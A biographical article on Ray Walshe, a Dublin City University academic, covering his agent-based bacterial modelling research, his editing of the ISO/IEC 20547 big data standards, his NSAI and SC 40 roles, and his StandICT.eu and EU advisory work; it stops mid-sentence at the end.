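# Ray Walshe: Dublin City University academic and AI standards expert

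## From software engineering to Dublin City University

Ray Walshe is a computing academic who worked as a software engineer for some years before joining Dublin City University (DCU) in 1995. He later helped to write international standards for big data, artificial intelligence (AI), the Internet of Things and IT governance. Standards are published documents from a recognised body that set out shared terms, requirements or methods, and they are normally voluntary. Walshe contributed as an expert of the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), which represents the country in European and international standards bodies.

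University lecturers often sit on such committees because standards bodies employ few technical authors and depend on experts lent by companies, public agencies and universities. DCU's School of Computing supplied more than one of these experts. Rory O'Connor, a professor who headed the school, also led Ireland's delegations to two international committees, one on software engineering and one on IT governance, according to his conference profile, *Rory O'Connor*. AI standards have since gained legal weight because the EU's AI Act relies on them to turn broad duties into requirements that a developer can check.

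### Industry, teaching and a seat on the Governing Authority

Searches found no current DCU staff page for Walshe and only one degree, an honours degree in electronic engineering from the University of Limerick. The degree is listed in a profile from about 2019 by StandICT.eu, a series of EU-funded projects that pay European experts to take part in standards work.

The fullest account of Walshe's career is DCU's 2021 *Ray Walshe Biography*. He worked as a software engineer, software consultant and project manager with LM Ericsson (the Swedish telecoms manufacturer), Software and Systems Engineering Limited and Siemens. The biography gives no dates for these jobs and does not specify which role he held at each company. He joined DCU's School of Computing in 1995. By 2021 he was teaching modules on AI, the Internet of Things and data governance to undergraduate, master's and PhD students, and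 he chaired the Graduate Diploma in Web Technologies.

He kept up his contacts with business. StandICT.eu credits him with three Invent awards for industry engagement. Techconnect Live, a Dublin technology conference, introduced him in *Ray Walshe* (2018) as the founder of Spark2Start, an event for startups, and as chief architect to several young companies. His talk there was about an app that gives employees personal exercise and nutrition plans.

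Walshe also sat on DCU's Governing Authority, which oversees the university. He won the seat in the summer of 2021, in DCU's first online election for the Authority. ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT Academic Appointed to DCU's Governing Authority* (2021) gave the term as five years, but he served a little over two because new legislation required DCU to reconstitute the body. According to DCU's *Governing Authority Meetings 2021-2022*, he was appointed on 29 July 2021 and attended four of the six meetings in the following academic year. The minutes in DCU's *Governing Authority Meeting* (2023) record the meeting of 18 October 2023 as his last, though he sent his apologies, and the old Authority's term ended at midnight on 9 November. The 2021 Authority had 31 members, while DCU's *Membership* page listed 19 in March 2026, without Walshe. The entry "Governing Authority (2023)" in *Ray Walshe*, a speaker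 profile for the IoT Week conference, therefore refers to the final year of a membership that began in 2021.

### Bacteria, supercomputers and the cloud

Walshe's earlier research was in computer modelling rather than standards. In 2008 he belonged to DCU's Centre for Scientific Computing and Complex Systems Modelling, where he and Marc Devocelle, a chemist at the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland, supervised Murphy's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Autonomous agent-based modelling of resistance frequencies in pathogenic bacteria*. The project produced a program called the Micro-Gen Bacterial Simulator.

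Micro-Gen is an agent-based model of a bacterial colony. It represents each bacterium as a small program with its own energy reserve and antibiotic damage, and the colony's behaviour emerges from many local encounters. Older mathematical models treat the colony as one quantity that grows at an average rate. The agent-based approach needs a lot of computing power, since a natural colony can hold more than ten million cells per millilitre, so Micro-Gen divides its simulated dish among the processors of a cluster. For a first test, the team used published data on three strains of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, to predict the lowest dose of penicillin, ampicillin and cephalothin that would stop each strain from growing. The predictions came close to the laboratory values, according to *An agent based approach to modelling microbial ecosystems*, a 2008 article in ERCIM News.

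The demand for processors explains Walshe's interest in supercomputing. The same year, he and Alessandro Curioni of IBM's Zurich laboratory wrote the introduction to a special theme on the subject in ERCIM News, the magazine of a European consortium for informatics and mathematics. It covers applications from weather forecasting to bone structure but includes no research of their own.

*A Computational Modelling Approach to Explore the Anti-Microbial Pro-Drug Delivery System* (2011), by Murphy, Walshe and Devocelle, shows the method most clearly of the Micro-Gen papers. Many bacteria defend themselves with an enzyme, β-lactamase, which inactivates penicillin and related antibiotics by cutting open a ring of atoms they share. Chemists had proposed using this enzyme to activate a pro-drug, an inactive compound containing the same ring. When the enzyme cuts the ring, the compound releases a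 different drug that kills the cell or stops its growth. Murphy and colleagues wanted to know which properties of the pro-drug and the bacteria determine whether this works.

They placed simulated bacteria on a flat grid of squares one micrometre wide. Nutrients, enzyme and drug spread from square to square by diffusion. Within each square the enzyme activates the pro-drug at a rate V:

V = kcat × [E] × [Ab] / (KM + [Ab])

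Here [E] and [Ab] are the local concentrations of enzyme and pro-drug, kcat is the number of molecules that one enzyme molecule can convert per second, and KM is the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its top speed. A second equation of the same form gives the rate at which the released drug disables its target inside the cell. The team gave the hypothetical pro-drug the values for penicillin G, which the enzyme cuts very efficiently, to examine the idea under favourable conditions.

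In the main runs they added 1.8 micrograms of pro-drug per millilitre after 3.3 hours of growth. Growth stopped only where the active drug exceeded about 0.8 micrograms per millilitre, which depended largely on the pro-drug's half-life. With a half-life of 16 minutes, the pro-drug decayed before enough of it became active, and the colony grew as if untreated. Growth stopped when the half-life was 1.4 hours or more. Faster enzyme production helped up to a point, but a tenfold increase at the top of the range did not stop growth for proportionately longer, apparently because the half-life had become the limit. Slower diffusion made the active drug build up around the cells more quickly, since less of it drifted away.

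The most interesting result was that the better the enzyme was at cutting the ring, the less pro-drug the treatment needed, which is the reverse of the pattern for ordinary penicillins. Murphy and colleagues inferred that such drugs could favour bacteria with weaker β-lactamase defences, the opposite of penicillin's effect, but they did not simulate evolution. They also assumed that only the enzyme activates the drug, and acknowledged that real samples may contain some active compound from the start. In their earlier work, the model's predicted doses for two real pro-drugs closely matched the measured ones. This gives some reason to trust the mechanism, but it is far from evidence about patients.

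By 2013 Walshe had moved to cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet. In *A comparison of on-premise to cloud migration approaches*, Claus Pahl, Huanhuan Xiong and Walshe (2013) studied how organisations move systems from their own machines to a provider's. They drew on interviews and focus groups with large cloud providers and independent consultants. They compared three cases, one for each layer that customers can rent (basic infrastructure, a platform for building software, or finished software), added the view of an independent systems integrator, and identified the steps the processes had in common. DCU also hosted the Irish Centre for Cloud Computing and Commerce, and announced at the launch that the centre's industry panel included Microsoft, Fujitsu, Intel and IBM. In an interview with Silicon Republic, Walshe argued that Ireland's technology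 firms should help small traditional businesses to choose and secure cloud services.

The Techconnect Live organisers listed Walshe's seat on a European Commission industry group for cloud computing, his work on a white paper about fog computing (processing data close to the devices that produce it) for the European standards organisation ETSI, and his editing of big data standards. No source describes the cloud work as his route into standards.

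Walshe's publications show a change of subject. After the cloud paper, the *Browse by Author* list in DORAS, DCU's research repository, has two more items by Walshe, both about standards. One is a 2017 book chapter on the need for big data standards, written with Jane Kernan, a colleague in the School of Computing. The other is the introduction to a 2020 journal issue on standards for big data and AI. *Big Data Standardization*, a version of Walshe and Kernan's argument for general readers, starts from the standards that people everywhere use in daily life. The DORAS list is far from complete, since it omits the bacterial papers.

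### Research centres and titles

Walshe later held research posts at two large publicly funded centres with a base at DCU, and profiles sometimes confuse the two. In 2018 Techconnect Live called him a "Funded Investigator" at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics, where he ran big data projects on health and human performance, power electronics and personal communication. StandICT.eu still listed him at Insight in about 2019. By 2021 he was a senior researcher at the ADAPT Centre, which works on AI for digital content and is shared by several Irish universities.

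ADAPT's researchers apply their work in media, the digital humanities, health, data governance and financial technology, and a design laboratory helps them turn results into products. Six companies have grown out of the centre, according to DCU's *Research & Innovation* page. ADAPT Centre's *Asst Prof Ray Walshe* lists AI, data governance, policy, privacy and ethics, and standards among his fields. In ADAPT Centre's *Professor Ray Walshe Wins NSAI 1997 Award*, he describes the centre as directly involved in developing technical standards. The latest dated source here for his affiliation with ADAPT is the centre's *ADAPT Senior Researcher Ray Walshe Appointed as the Vice President of EURAS* (2022), which reports his election to office in a European society for research on standards.

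His academic title varies more than his affiliation, even within DCU.

| Title | Who used it | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | StandICT.eu | Expert profile, about 2019 |
| Assistant professor | DCU | Biography, 2021 |
| Professor | ADAPT Centre | News item, August 2021 |
| Associate professor | DCU | Governing Authority attendance record, 2021–22 |
| "Prof" | ADAPT Centre | News item, July 2022 |
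| "Prof" | DCU | Governing Authority minutes, October 2023 |
| "Mr" | DCU | School of Computing research page, undated |

Most of these titles are compatible. DCU uses "Prof" loosely. The minutes of October 2023 use it for two academics whose appointments as full professors the Authority was only then approving. "Mr" reflects degrees more than rank, so it does not conflict with an assistant professorship. The School of Computing uses "Dr" for most of the colleagues on the same page, which suggests that it had no doctorate on record for Walshe.

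Assistant professor and associate professor are different ranks. A promotion in 2021 or 2022 would explain the change, but no announcement has surfaced, and the IoT Week profile lists him as "Asst Professor" alongside the Governing Authority entry for 2023. That profile copies much of the 2021 biography, so the title may be out of date. Assistant professor is still the better-supported title because DCU used it in the only document it wrote to describe his post.

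### How a standard comes about

The members of a standards committee are countries, so a person's rank counts for little. Each country has one national body in ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and one in IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. NSAI holds the Irish membership. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, and one of its subcommittees, SC 42, writes standards on AI and big data.

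A project usually begins when a national body proposes it. The countries active in the subcommittee vote on the proposal, and several must promise to provide experts before work can start. The subcommittee then assigns the project to a working group. National bodies nominate the group's members, but the members contribute as individual experts and can disagree with their own country's position.

The convenor and the editor have particular influence at this stage. The convenor leads the working group, runs its meetings and judges when it has reached consensus. The editor drafts the standard and works the committee's comments into it. The editor chooses the wording that everyone else reacts to, but cannot overrule the group.

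Each interested country has a mirror committee, a national committee that follows the international one. Its members read the drafts, agree on the country's comments and votes, and choose delegates to defend them. The working group accepts, amends or rejects each comment, and the editor prepares the next draft. There may be several rounds before the text goes to a formal ballot, in which each country has one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions are not counted. If the experts then make technical changes, a final draft needs another vote. ISO and IEC then publish the standard, and national bodies may adopt it as their own.

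The European committees CEN and CENELEC follow a similar process, except that larger countries' votes weigh more and every member must adopt the result and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The European Commission can also ask them for a standard that supports a particular EU law. If the Commission is satisfied with the text, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The company can also ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way.

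The joint committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 does this work for the AI Act. An international standard from SC 42 does not by itself give a presumption of conformity, however widely companies use it. JTC 21 can adopt the text as a European standard, but the presumption applies only once the Commission publishes a reference to that standard.

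## Work for Ireland on international standards committees

Walshe's earliest dated standards work was on big data, meaning datasets too large, fast-moving or varied for traditional software to process efficiently. JTC 1 set up a big data study group in November 2013 and replaced it a year later with a working group, WG 9. Wo Chang of the US standards agency NIST convened both groups. WG 9 was to write a vocabulary and a general model of big data systems that other JTC 1 committees could build on. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *WG 9 Big Data* (2017), the group held its fourth meeting in Dublin from 8 to 11 March 2016, after meetings in Germany, Spain and Brazil.

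Walshe organised the public workshop that accompanied the Dublin meeting. NSAI's notice, *International Workshop on Big Data Standards*, lists him as chair of a four-person organising committee that included Chang. The workshop drew 16 speakers and more than 50 other participants. The notice asked speakers to apply by 22 February 2016 and is the earliest dated record found of his work with NSAI. He may have started sooner, since NSAI wrote in 2020 that he had been active on several of its committees "for many years". His work in WG 9 cannot have begun before November 2014, when the group was created.

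In 2016 he also headed Ireland's delegation to WG 9. In June of that year, the American standards body ANSI listed Ireland among nine countries with active experts in the group (*ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee on IT Seeks Global Experts for Working Group*, 2016). The workshop became a series that travelled to China and the United States and returned to DCU in August 2017. Walshe started it to publicise WG 9's work, according to an interview prepared by Michel (2017) for Irish Tech News.

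At its 2017 plenary, JTC 1 disbanded WG 9 and transferred the group's projects, along with Walshe's unfinished drafts, to the new AI subcommittee, SC 42.

### The ISO/IEC 20547 series

The drafts belonged to ISO/IEC 20547, a five-part series on the design of big data systems. The series uses the terms defined in ISO/IEC 20546, a vocabulary standard. Part 3 contains the model, and the other parts help people apply it.

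| Part | Type and year | What it does | Walshe's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical report, 2020 | Introduces the model and gives a process for applying it to a real system | Editor or co-editor |
| 2 | Technical report, 2018 | Collects examples of big data use and draws technical considerations from them | Editor or co-editor |
| 3 | International standard, 2020 | Sets out the model | Led the project |
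| 4 | International standard | Covers security and privacy issues particular to big data | None listed |
| 5 | Technical report, 2018 | Lists relevant standards, finds gaps and sets priorities for new work | Editor or co-editor |

The roles come from NSAI's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) and the dates from StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC JTC1 SC42*. Part 3 is the only full standard among the four documents Walshe edited. The other three are technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements. JTC 1's security subcommittee, SC 27, took charge of Part 4.

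NSAI does not say which of the three reports he was the main editor of. In 2016 he led Parts 2 and 3 for WG 9 and assisted David Boyd, an American expert, on Part 1. Part 3 also had co-editors from the United States, China and Japan. He was not yet an editor of Part 5, so he probably joined that project later.

Part 2 supplied the source material, in a draft of more than 300 pages. NIST's public working group had collected 51 examples of big data use in nine fields, including astronomy, defence, energy and healthcare. Part 5 starts instead from the standards that already existed or were under development. ISO/IEC (2018) describes its priorities for future standards as the result of a gap analysis, which compares what exists with what users need.

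### The two views in Part 3

Part 3 is a reference architecture, a general model for designing, describing or comparing particular systems. For example, a government department that receives three bids for a data platform can use it to describe all three in the same terms. ISO/IEC (2020) distinguishes four views of a system but covers only two, the user view and the functional view. It leaves out how to build and install the system because those choices depend on the technologies and vendors involved.

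The user view describes who does what. It separates parties, which are people or organisations, from roles, which are sets of activities with a common purpose. One party can hold several roles at once. There are five roles:

- The data provider supplies data to the system.
- The application provider collects the data, prepares and analyses it, presents the results and transfers data to others.
- The framework provider supplies the computers, storage and networks, the platforms that organise the data, and the processing power.
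- The service partner supports the others by developing services, auditing them or setting requirements for the whole system.
- The data consumer receives the data or the results.

The application provider, framework provider and service partner roles divide into sub-roles, each with its own activities. Data preparation, for instance, consists of converting data from one format to another, checking it, correcting errors and combining datasets. A processing provider can handle data in large batches when nobody needs an immediate answer, or as a continuous stream of small items when response time is critical.

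The functional view describes the functional components the system needs to carry out these activities. For example, the software that performs the user-view activity of checking data is a functional component. Part 3 sorts the components into four layers (resource, platform, processing and application) and adds a group of functions that several layers use. A real system need not contain every layer or component. Security and privacy, management, and data governance apply throughout both views because no role or layer can deal with them alone.

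This hypothetical example, which is not from the standard, shows how the roles work. A hospital wants to let a company use its chest scans to develop an AI system, and a university data service prepares the scans for release.

| Party | Role in Part 3 | Task in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Data provider, and service partner as "system orchestrator" | Supplies the scans and sets the privacy and security requirements |
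| University data service | Application provider | Collects the scans, converts them to one format, checks and corrects the records, and transfers them |
| Cloud company | Framework provider | Stores the scans and supplies computing power |
| Independent reviewer | Service partner, as auditor | Tests whether the service meets the agreed requirements |
| AI developer | Data consumer | Receives the prepared scans |

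If the developer later sold the hospital a service that reads new scans, the developer would become an application provider, because it would be analysing data for someone else, and the hospital would be a consumer as well as a provider. Training could use scans sent in batches each night, while emergency cases would need stream processing.

The model also helps to show who is responsible for what. Under Part 3, the application provider applies data quality rules and the auditor assesses quality, so if the developer found that many scans had the wrong patient's age attached, the parties would know whose checks to examine first. Part 3 does not cover whether the hospital may lawfully share the scans, and it does not prescribe a technical solution.

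### A data standard in an AI committee

SC 42, an AI committee, became responsible for a big data standard partly because it inherited the project. The two subjects are also linked in practice, because a machine learning system derives its behaviour from data, and errors in collecting, labelling or combining that data can become errors in the system. SC 42 has a working group on data, WG 2, which drafted the final text of Part 3. In 2021 the subcommittee started projects on the data life cycle and on data quality for analytics and machine learning, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

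Part 3, Walshe's main editorial achievement, is a standard for the data systems on which AI often depends, and it has little to do with AI models. It defines data quality, data governance and the data life cycle, but not machine learning, and it contains no rules for testing or controlling a model. None of the standards it requires readers to consult is about AI.

Several of the standards that Part 3 relies on concern the governance of IT and data. They come from SC 40, another JTC 1 subcommittee, where Walshe later took a leading post.

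### Chair of the Irish Internet of Things committee

NSAI organises its work in this field through the ICT Standards Consultative Committee (ICTSCC). NSAI's *ICT Standards Committee* describes it as both the Irish mirror committee for JTC 1 and the parent of smaller committees on individual subjects. Walshe chaired the committee on the Internet of Things (networks of sensors, machines and other connected devices). It mirrors JTC 1's subcommittee SC 41, which also covers digital twins (computer models kept up to date with data from the physical objects they represent).

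According to the 2020 report, Walshe had "recently" become chair. According to the 2021 report, NSAI re-established the committee that year with a core group that he led. The two accounts are consistent if he took over a largely inactive committee and then restarted it. The members followed most of SC 41's work but were mainly interested in digital twins. They planned a recruitment drive for 2022.

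NSAI's subject committees generally meet at least twice a year, and the chair leads the discussions. Walshe's committee was one of the less active ones. NSAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) still lists him as chair, but it shows that membership had fallen from 24 to 17 and that his committee had 14 ballots that year, compared with 63 for the AI committee.

David Filip, not Walshe, led the AI committee from its formation in 2018, and the reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022 list him as chair. Filip worked at the ADAPT Centre and Trinity College Dublin, and later at Huawei. He also convened SC 42's working group on trustworthy AI, for which NSAI provided the secretariat. Another Irish expert, Marta Janczarski, became project editor of the international standard on AI management systems. Walshe held a separate seat on an advisory board of the European AI committee, JTC 21, which DCU lists from 2021.

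### Convenor for IT governance

In 2021 Walshe became convenor of SC 40's WG 1, which writes standards on the governance of IT. This was his most senior post in JTC 1 because he now led an international group. Brian McAuliffe of HP chaired the Irish committee that followed SC 40's work.

Governance here means a board or other governing body deciding what technology should do for the organisation and how much risk to accept. Management means carrying out those decisions. The group's central standard, ISO/IEC 38500, gives governing bodies principles for governance. Experts often confuse governance with management, and WG 1 has put much effort into separating the two across JTC 1's standards.

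The new convenor took over a programme of four projects, listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 40 Business Plan 2021* (2021): a revision of ISO/IEC 38500, a method for assessing how well an organisation governs its IT, guidelines for classifying data, and a document on digital platforms shared by several organisations. NSAI hoped the appointment would help it interest the Irish government's data governance committee in the 38500 series.

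A fifth project, ISO/IEC 38507, was shared with SC 42 and dealt directly with AI. It gives governing bodies guidance on overseeing their organisation's use of AI so that it is effective, efficient and acceptable. The standard is the closest link between Walshe's governance post and AI, but he can claim little credit for the text through that post, because a joint working group of the two subcommittees was responsible for it and the countries had finished voting on the full draft by July 2021.

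The revised ISO/IEC 38500 appeared in 2024. Walshe was convenor for at least the early part of the revision, though the editor was responsible for drafting it. The effect of such standards is hard to measure. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 40 Business Plan 2025* (2025) states that many countries adopt SC 40's standards but that actual use is harder to establish.

### An award and two liaison roles

On 13 October 2021 NSAI named Walshe the 2021 winner of its 1997 Award, which goes to committee members for significant contributions over many years. Two NSAI standards officers, Noleen Campbell and Barry Smith, nominated him, according to the ADAPT Centre. Smith is NSAI's contact for the ICTSCC. The award is therefore good evidence that the staff who ran the committees valued his work, but it is not an outside assessment of the standards.

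Walshe's IoT Week profile also lists him as SC 42's liaison to the European Commission and to AG 15, JTC 1's advisory group on standards and regulation. A liaison passes information and comments between two bodies so that they do not duplicate or contradict each other's work. Both roles concerned the relationship between technical standards and law, which mattered more as the EU prepared its AI Act. The profile is undated, but its newest entry is from 2023, and it gives no start date for either role.

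### Which posts continue

Walshe's editorships ended when the documents were published. His other posts are harder to trace because NSAI stopped printing names. NSAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report 2025* (2025) show an active Internet of Things committee with ten members but do not name its chair. The Internet of Things was on NSAI's list of key areas in 2022 but not in either of those years. Walshe may still be chair, but the last annual report to confirm it covers 2022.

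There is some evidence that Walshe no longer convenes SC 40's governance group, WG 1. NSAI's 2024 and 2025 reports list the leadership roles that Irish experts hold. They include both the convenor and the secretariat for SC 42's group on trustworthy AI, but only the secretariat for WG 1. NSAI would probably have listed the WG 1 convenor too if an Irish expert still held the role. The omission could be an oversight, but it suggests that Walshe's term had ended by the time of the 2024 report. The Irish committee that follows SC 40 had also gone dormant by then. SC 40's 2025 plan mentions recent changes of convenor but doesn't name anyone in WG 1.

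Both NSAI reports also list an unnamed liaison from JTC 1 to the European Commission. Walshe's profile describes a similar role, but only for SC 42, so the reports do not show that he is the JTC 1 liaison.

NSAI planned to host JTC 1's plenary in Dublin in November 2026, with more than 100 delegates from about 40 countries. It did not name Walshe or any other delegate in its published plans.

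## European projects, advisory posts and public arguments

While Walshe was editing the ISO/IEC 20547 series, he began to advise StandICT.eu, which pays European experts to work on standards. A standard takes years of meetings, and the experts' employers usually bear the cost, so small firms, universities and independent specialists find it hard to take part without a grant.

### How StandICT.eu awards its grants

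StandICT.eu's open calls each last one or two months. Applicants propose a specific piece of work in a standards committee, such as convening a working group or commenting on a draft. The subject must come from the Commission's Rolling Plan for ICT Standardisation, a list of priorities updated every year. The project checks eligibility, outside evaluators score each proposal out of ten, and the highest-ranked proposals receive money. Applicants learn the result after about 35 days. Under the current rules, set out in StandICT.eu's *Open Calls fellowship programme*, a long grant pays up to €10,000 for up to nine months' work, and a short one pays up to €5,000 for three months. One person can win several grants, up to a total of €50,000 over three years.

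The project calls the winners fellows and publishes an impact report on each call, in which the fellows explain which gap they addressed, what they produced and what remains to be done. In *Following the Fellows*, edited by Muscella, Marill and colleagues (2023), Erik Andersen, an independent Danish expert, describes editing a standard for the orderly replacement of old encryption algorithms, which quantum computing will make necessary. The fellowship led to a second edition of the standard. These accounts show what the money paid for, but they are weaker evidence of impact because the fellows assess their own work and often cannot yet know whether anyone will use the standard.

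StandICT.eu is now in its fourth edition. The year in an edition's name does not reliably show when it ran. StandICT.eu 2026 ran from January 2023 to December 2025, according to Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute that took part.

| Edition | Dates | Applications | Share funded | Chair of the advisory group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StandICT.eu | 2018–19 | 500 | 50% | Emmanuel Darmois, then Walshe |
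| StandICT.eu 2023 | September 2020 to August 2023 | 693 | 48% | Walshe |
| StandICT.eu 2026 | January 2023 to December 2025 | 961 | 36% | Harshvardhan Pandit |
| StandICT.eu 2029 | From October 2025 | 143 in the second call | 55% in the second call | No name found |

The 2023–25 edition awarded all but €489 of its €2.925 million budget over nine calls. The 342 grants averaged about €8,550. AI received the most grants (66), followed by cybersecurity (60), according to StandICT.eu. The last call, in June 2025, attracted a record 120 applications, of which 42 received a total of €313,391, according to the project's impact report (StandICT.eu, 2025), though its website counts 119 applications. The success rate fell from the previous edition because applications rose by more than a third while the budget stayed about the same.

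DCU was the financial coordinator of this edition and led work on its standards observatory. Trust-IT Services, an Italian company, was the technical coordinator and led the project as a whole, according to StandICT.eu's list of partners.

According to StandICT.eu's *Europe's contributions to ICT Standardisation globally*, Walshe chaired the external advisory group in the second year of the project's first edition. He chaired it again in the 2020–23 edition, when he was also DCU's research partner in the project. The group helped to keep the list of eligible subjects up to date, so as chair Walshe could influence which subjects qualified for money, but outside evaluators scored the individual proposals. Pandit had replaced him as chair by the time of the report on the 2023–25 edition's first call, which closed in July 2023.

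The project's partners launched StandICT.eu 2026's successor, StandICT.eu 2029, in Pisa on 16 October 2025. It has fewer but longer calls and a new grant for holding international standards meetings in Europe, according to Trust-IT's *StandICT.eu 2029*. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, lists six calls and €4.2 million for fellowships, with DCU still a partner. In the second call, which closed in April 2026, 78 applicants won €675,953. Of these grants, 34 were for AI, and StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2* had asked particularly for work in JTC 21, the committee behind the AI Act standards. A new Foresight Committee Board advises the project. Searches found no page that gives Walshe a role in this edition.

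### The observatory and its report on AI standards

Walshe was also director of EUOS, the StandICT.eu observatory that maps standards so that experts can see what exists before they start something new. It consists of a public database and expert working groups. In mid-2022 it had more than 100 experts in eleven groups, ten on technologies, including AI, blockchain and digital twins, and one on education.

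Each technology group looks for documents that standards bodies have published, are drafting or are considering. The chair and members then write a landscape report listing what they found. The usual next step is to look for gaps in the list, according to StandICT.eu's *On performing A Standardization Landscape research*.

In 2021, the group on AI produced one of the earliest landscape reports, *Report of TWG AI*. The group's chair, Lindsay Frost, edited it, and Walshe and Silvana Muscella, the head of Trust-IT, were the series editors. The report covers European and international standards bodies, public authorities, five individual countries and several industry groups. Each entry typically has a title, a link, a summary and a category such as ethics, data or security. A company that wants to check its training data for bias can use the report to find which committees already work on the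 problem. The group deliberately left the question of which documents are best to a later analysis of gaps.

The group took its summaries from public material, and some errors got through. The first entry is a European roadmap from 2019, but its summary is about what "federal agencies" should do to improve their knowledge of AI standards, so the text evidently belongs to an American document. Frost invited readers to report mistakes so the group could correct the database. Gap analysis took longer than planned. EUOS groups produced their first gap reports in the 2023–25 edition, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

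The database's early size is uncertain. JTC 1's account of a 2021 talk by Walshe mentions more than 5,000 standards, but the project reported 2,851 records to the Commission for the period to June 2024. The earlier figure may have included material that the project later removed or counted differently.

The latest dated source that names Walshe as director of EUOS is from January 2023. DCU led the observatory after that date, but that does not show that he was still its director.

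### Help for research projects

HSbooster.eu matches research teams with experienced advisers for up to three months. The EU funds a lot of research whose results could improve a standard, but few research teams know which committee to approach or how to write a proposal for it. An adviser can identify the relevant standards, say where a new or revised one is needed, and explain how the committee works.

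Walshe chaired HSbooster.eu's external advisory group, which gave strategic guidance and suggested urgent subjects for its calls. In *The EU Standardisation Booster*, a talk given in mid-2022, Walshe (2022) described a €2 million project that would run from April 2022 to March 2024 and aimed to recruit 250 advisers and provide 500 consultations. At the time of the talk, it had recruited 57 advisers and had not yet begun the consultations.

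In the same slides, he presented the standards work of Adra-e, a €4 million project supporting a European partnership on AI, data and robotics. Adra-e planned its own standards observatory, built on the one at StandICT.eu, and an expert group to compare standards with EU regulation.

Walshe also co-led ELITE-S, a fellowship programme on standards for emerging technologies, according to a 2021 ADAPT Centre profile. A fellowship programme can prepare researchers to join standards committees, whereas StandICT.eu mostly pays people who already know how the committees work. No source specifies what Walshe did as co-lead or how long he held the post.

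### Advisory appointments

Walshe took up most of his advisory posts between 2019 and 2022, when the EU was preparing its AI Act and several international bodies were looking for AI experts.

| From | Organisation | Post | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | World Economic Forum | Digital Leader | 2021 |
| 2019 | IEEE European Public Policy Committee | Lead of the AI working group | 2021 |
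| 2020 | OECD Network of Experts on AI | Member | Now a former participant |
| 2021 | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Member of the strategic advisory board | 2021 |
| 2021 | European Commission | Member of advisory groups | 2021 |
| By 2021 | UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) | Chair of network development for gender-responsive standards | 2021 |
| By 2021 | Big Data Value Association | Chair of the standards task force | July 2022 |
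| 2022 | European Academy for Standardisation (EURAS) | Vice president | July 2022 |

The posts had different purposes. The European committee of IEEE, a professional association of engineers, comments on technology policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gets advice on AI policy from its expert network. UNECE's work on gender deals with standards that suit one sex better than the other, such as protective equipment sizes based on men's bodies. The Big Data Value Association brings together companies and researchers. EURAS, founded in Hamburg in 1993, promotes research and teaching about standards through an annual conference and a yearbook.

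The seat at JTC 21 is the closest of these posts to AI regulation, but DCU's biography gives no detail about it. According to the European Commission, JTC 21 has a Strategic Advisory Group that deals with matters affecting all the committee's standards, such as who takes part. If this is the board DCU meant, Walshe advised on the programme as a whole and may not have drafted any of its standards.

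No source found shows Walshe holding any of these posts in 2026. Only the OECD has recorded that his role ended, and its profile describes him as a "Former ONE AI participant". His other posts may also have ended, since such appointments often have fixed terms, but organisations seldom announce departures and old biographies stay online.

### The case for common standards

Walshe's public arguments are about why standards matter and who should write them. He has seldom discussed what an AI standard should require.

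Walshe has argued most often that common standards let data and AI systems work together across companies, sectors and borders. In *AI and Data Governance and Standards* (2022), he summarized this as "Standardization = Interoperability". AI depends on data from many technologies, including connected devices and cloud services, and is used in fields as different as farming and finance. If each field describes its data differently, someone has to convert the data before a system can combine them. Walshe therefore treated medical, manufacturing and agricultural data as "just DATA" that need common standards.

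His main example was the data space, an arrangement in which organisations keep their data in place and share them with trusted partners only when necessary. A data space has no central owner who can impose one format on everyone, so the participants must agree in advance on what the data mean and how to protect them. Walshe described Gaia-X, a European initiative that aims to connect many cloud providers in this way through a common standard. He also pointed to the EU's Data Governance Act, under which a board of experts advises the Commission on which standards several sectors should share.

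This argument is strong for formats and definitions but weaker for standards that support a law. Medical records carry legal duties that readings from a factory machine usually do not. An international standard also may not fit European law. The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It found the standard unsuitable because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. A company that works in several regions may therefore need to follow two standards on the same subject.

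### European leadership and the supply of experts

Walshe also wants Europe to lead in writing shared standards. The case for this is that companies have an advantage when a standard reflects technology they already understand, and that European values such as privacy are easier to protect in standards that Europeans helped draft. But other regions can reason the same way, and competition between them could produce rival standards and less interoperability.

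Walshe has worked through existing international bodies. In 2021 he spoke about European leadership at the annual conference of the Society for Standards Professionals, whose members write and use standards. "To avoid silos the key is collaboration and not duplication," he said, according to JTC 1's *Supporting International Standards Development Through Collaboration*. He preferred bringing experts together over creating new working groups. In a statement to Irish Tech News for *European Observatory for ICT Standardisation*, he credited EUOS with "Global Leadership" and praised the participation of experts from six continents.

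StandICT.eu's results only partly fit this approach. Most fellows worked in established committees, but the 2023–25 edition also counted 47 new working groups among its achievements. Some may have filled real gaps, but the number alone does not show whether they did or whether they duplicated other work. Countries, not experts, vote in ISO and IEC ballots, so grants cannot add European votes. But more European experts can draft text, comment on it and take leading posts. The 2023–25 fellows included 82 who chaired or convened a committee or group, alone or jointly.

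These plans depend on a supply of new experts, the subject of *Future Standardisation Education*, by Assunção, Blind and colleagues (2023). Walshe was one of its 21 authors. The report followed a three-hour online workshop on 18 January 2023, where he spoke on one panel and moderated another about attracting new professionals. It was background for a meeting of the EU's High-Level Forum on European Standardisation two days later.

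Assunção and colleagues argued that demand for people trained in standards was growing while experienced experts retired and student numbers fell. Universities find the subject hard to place because it crosses so many disciplines, and academics get little career credit for committee work. The authors recommended:

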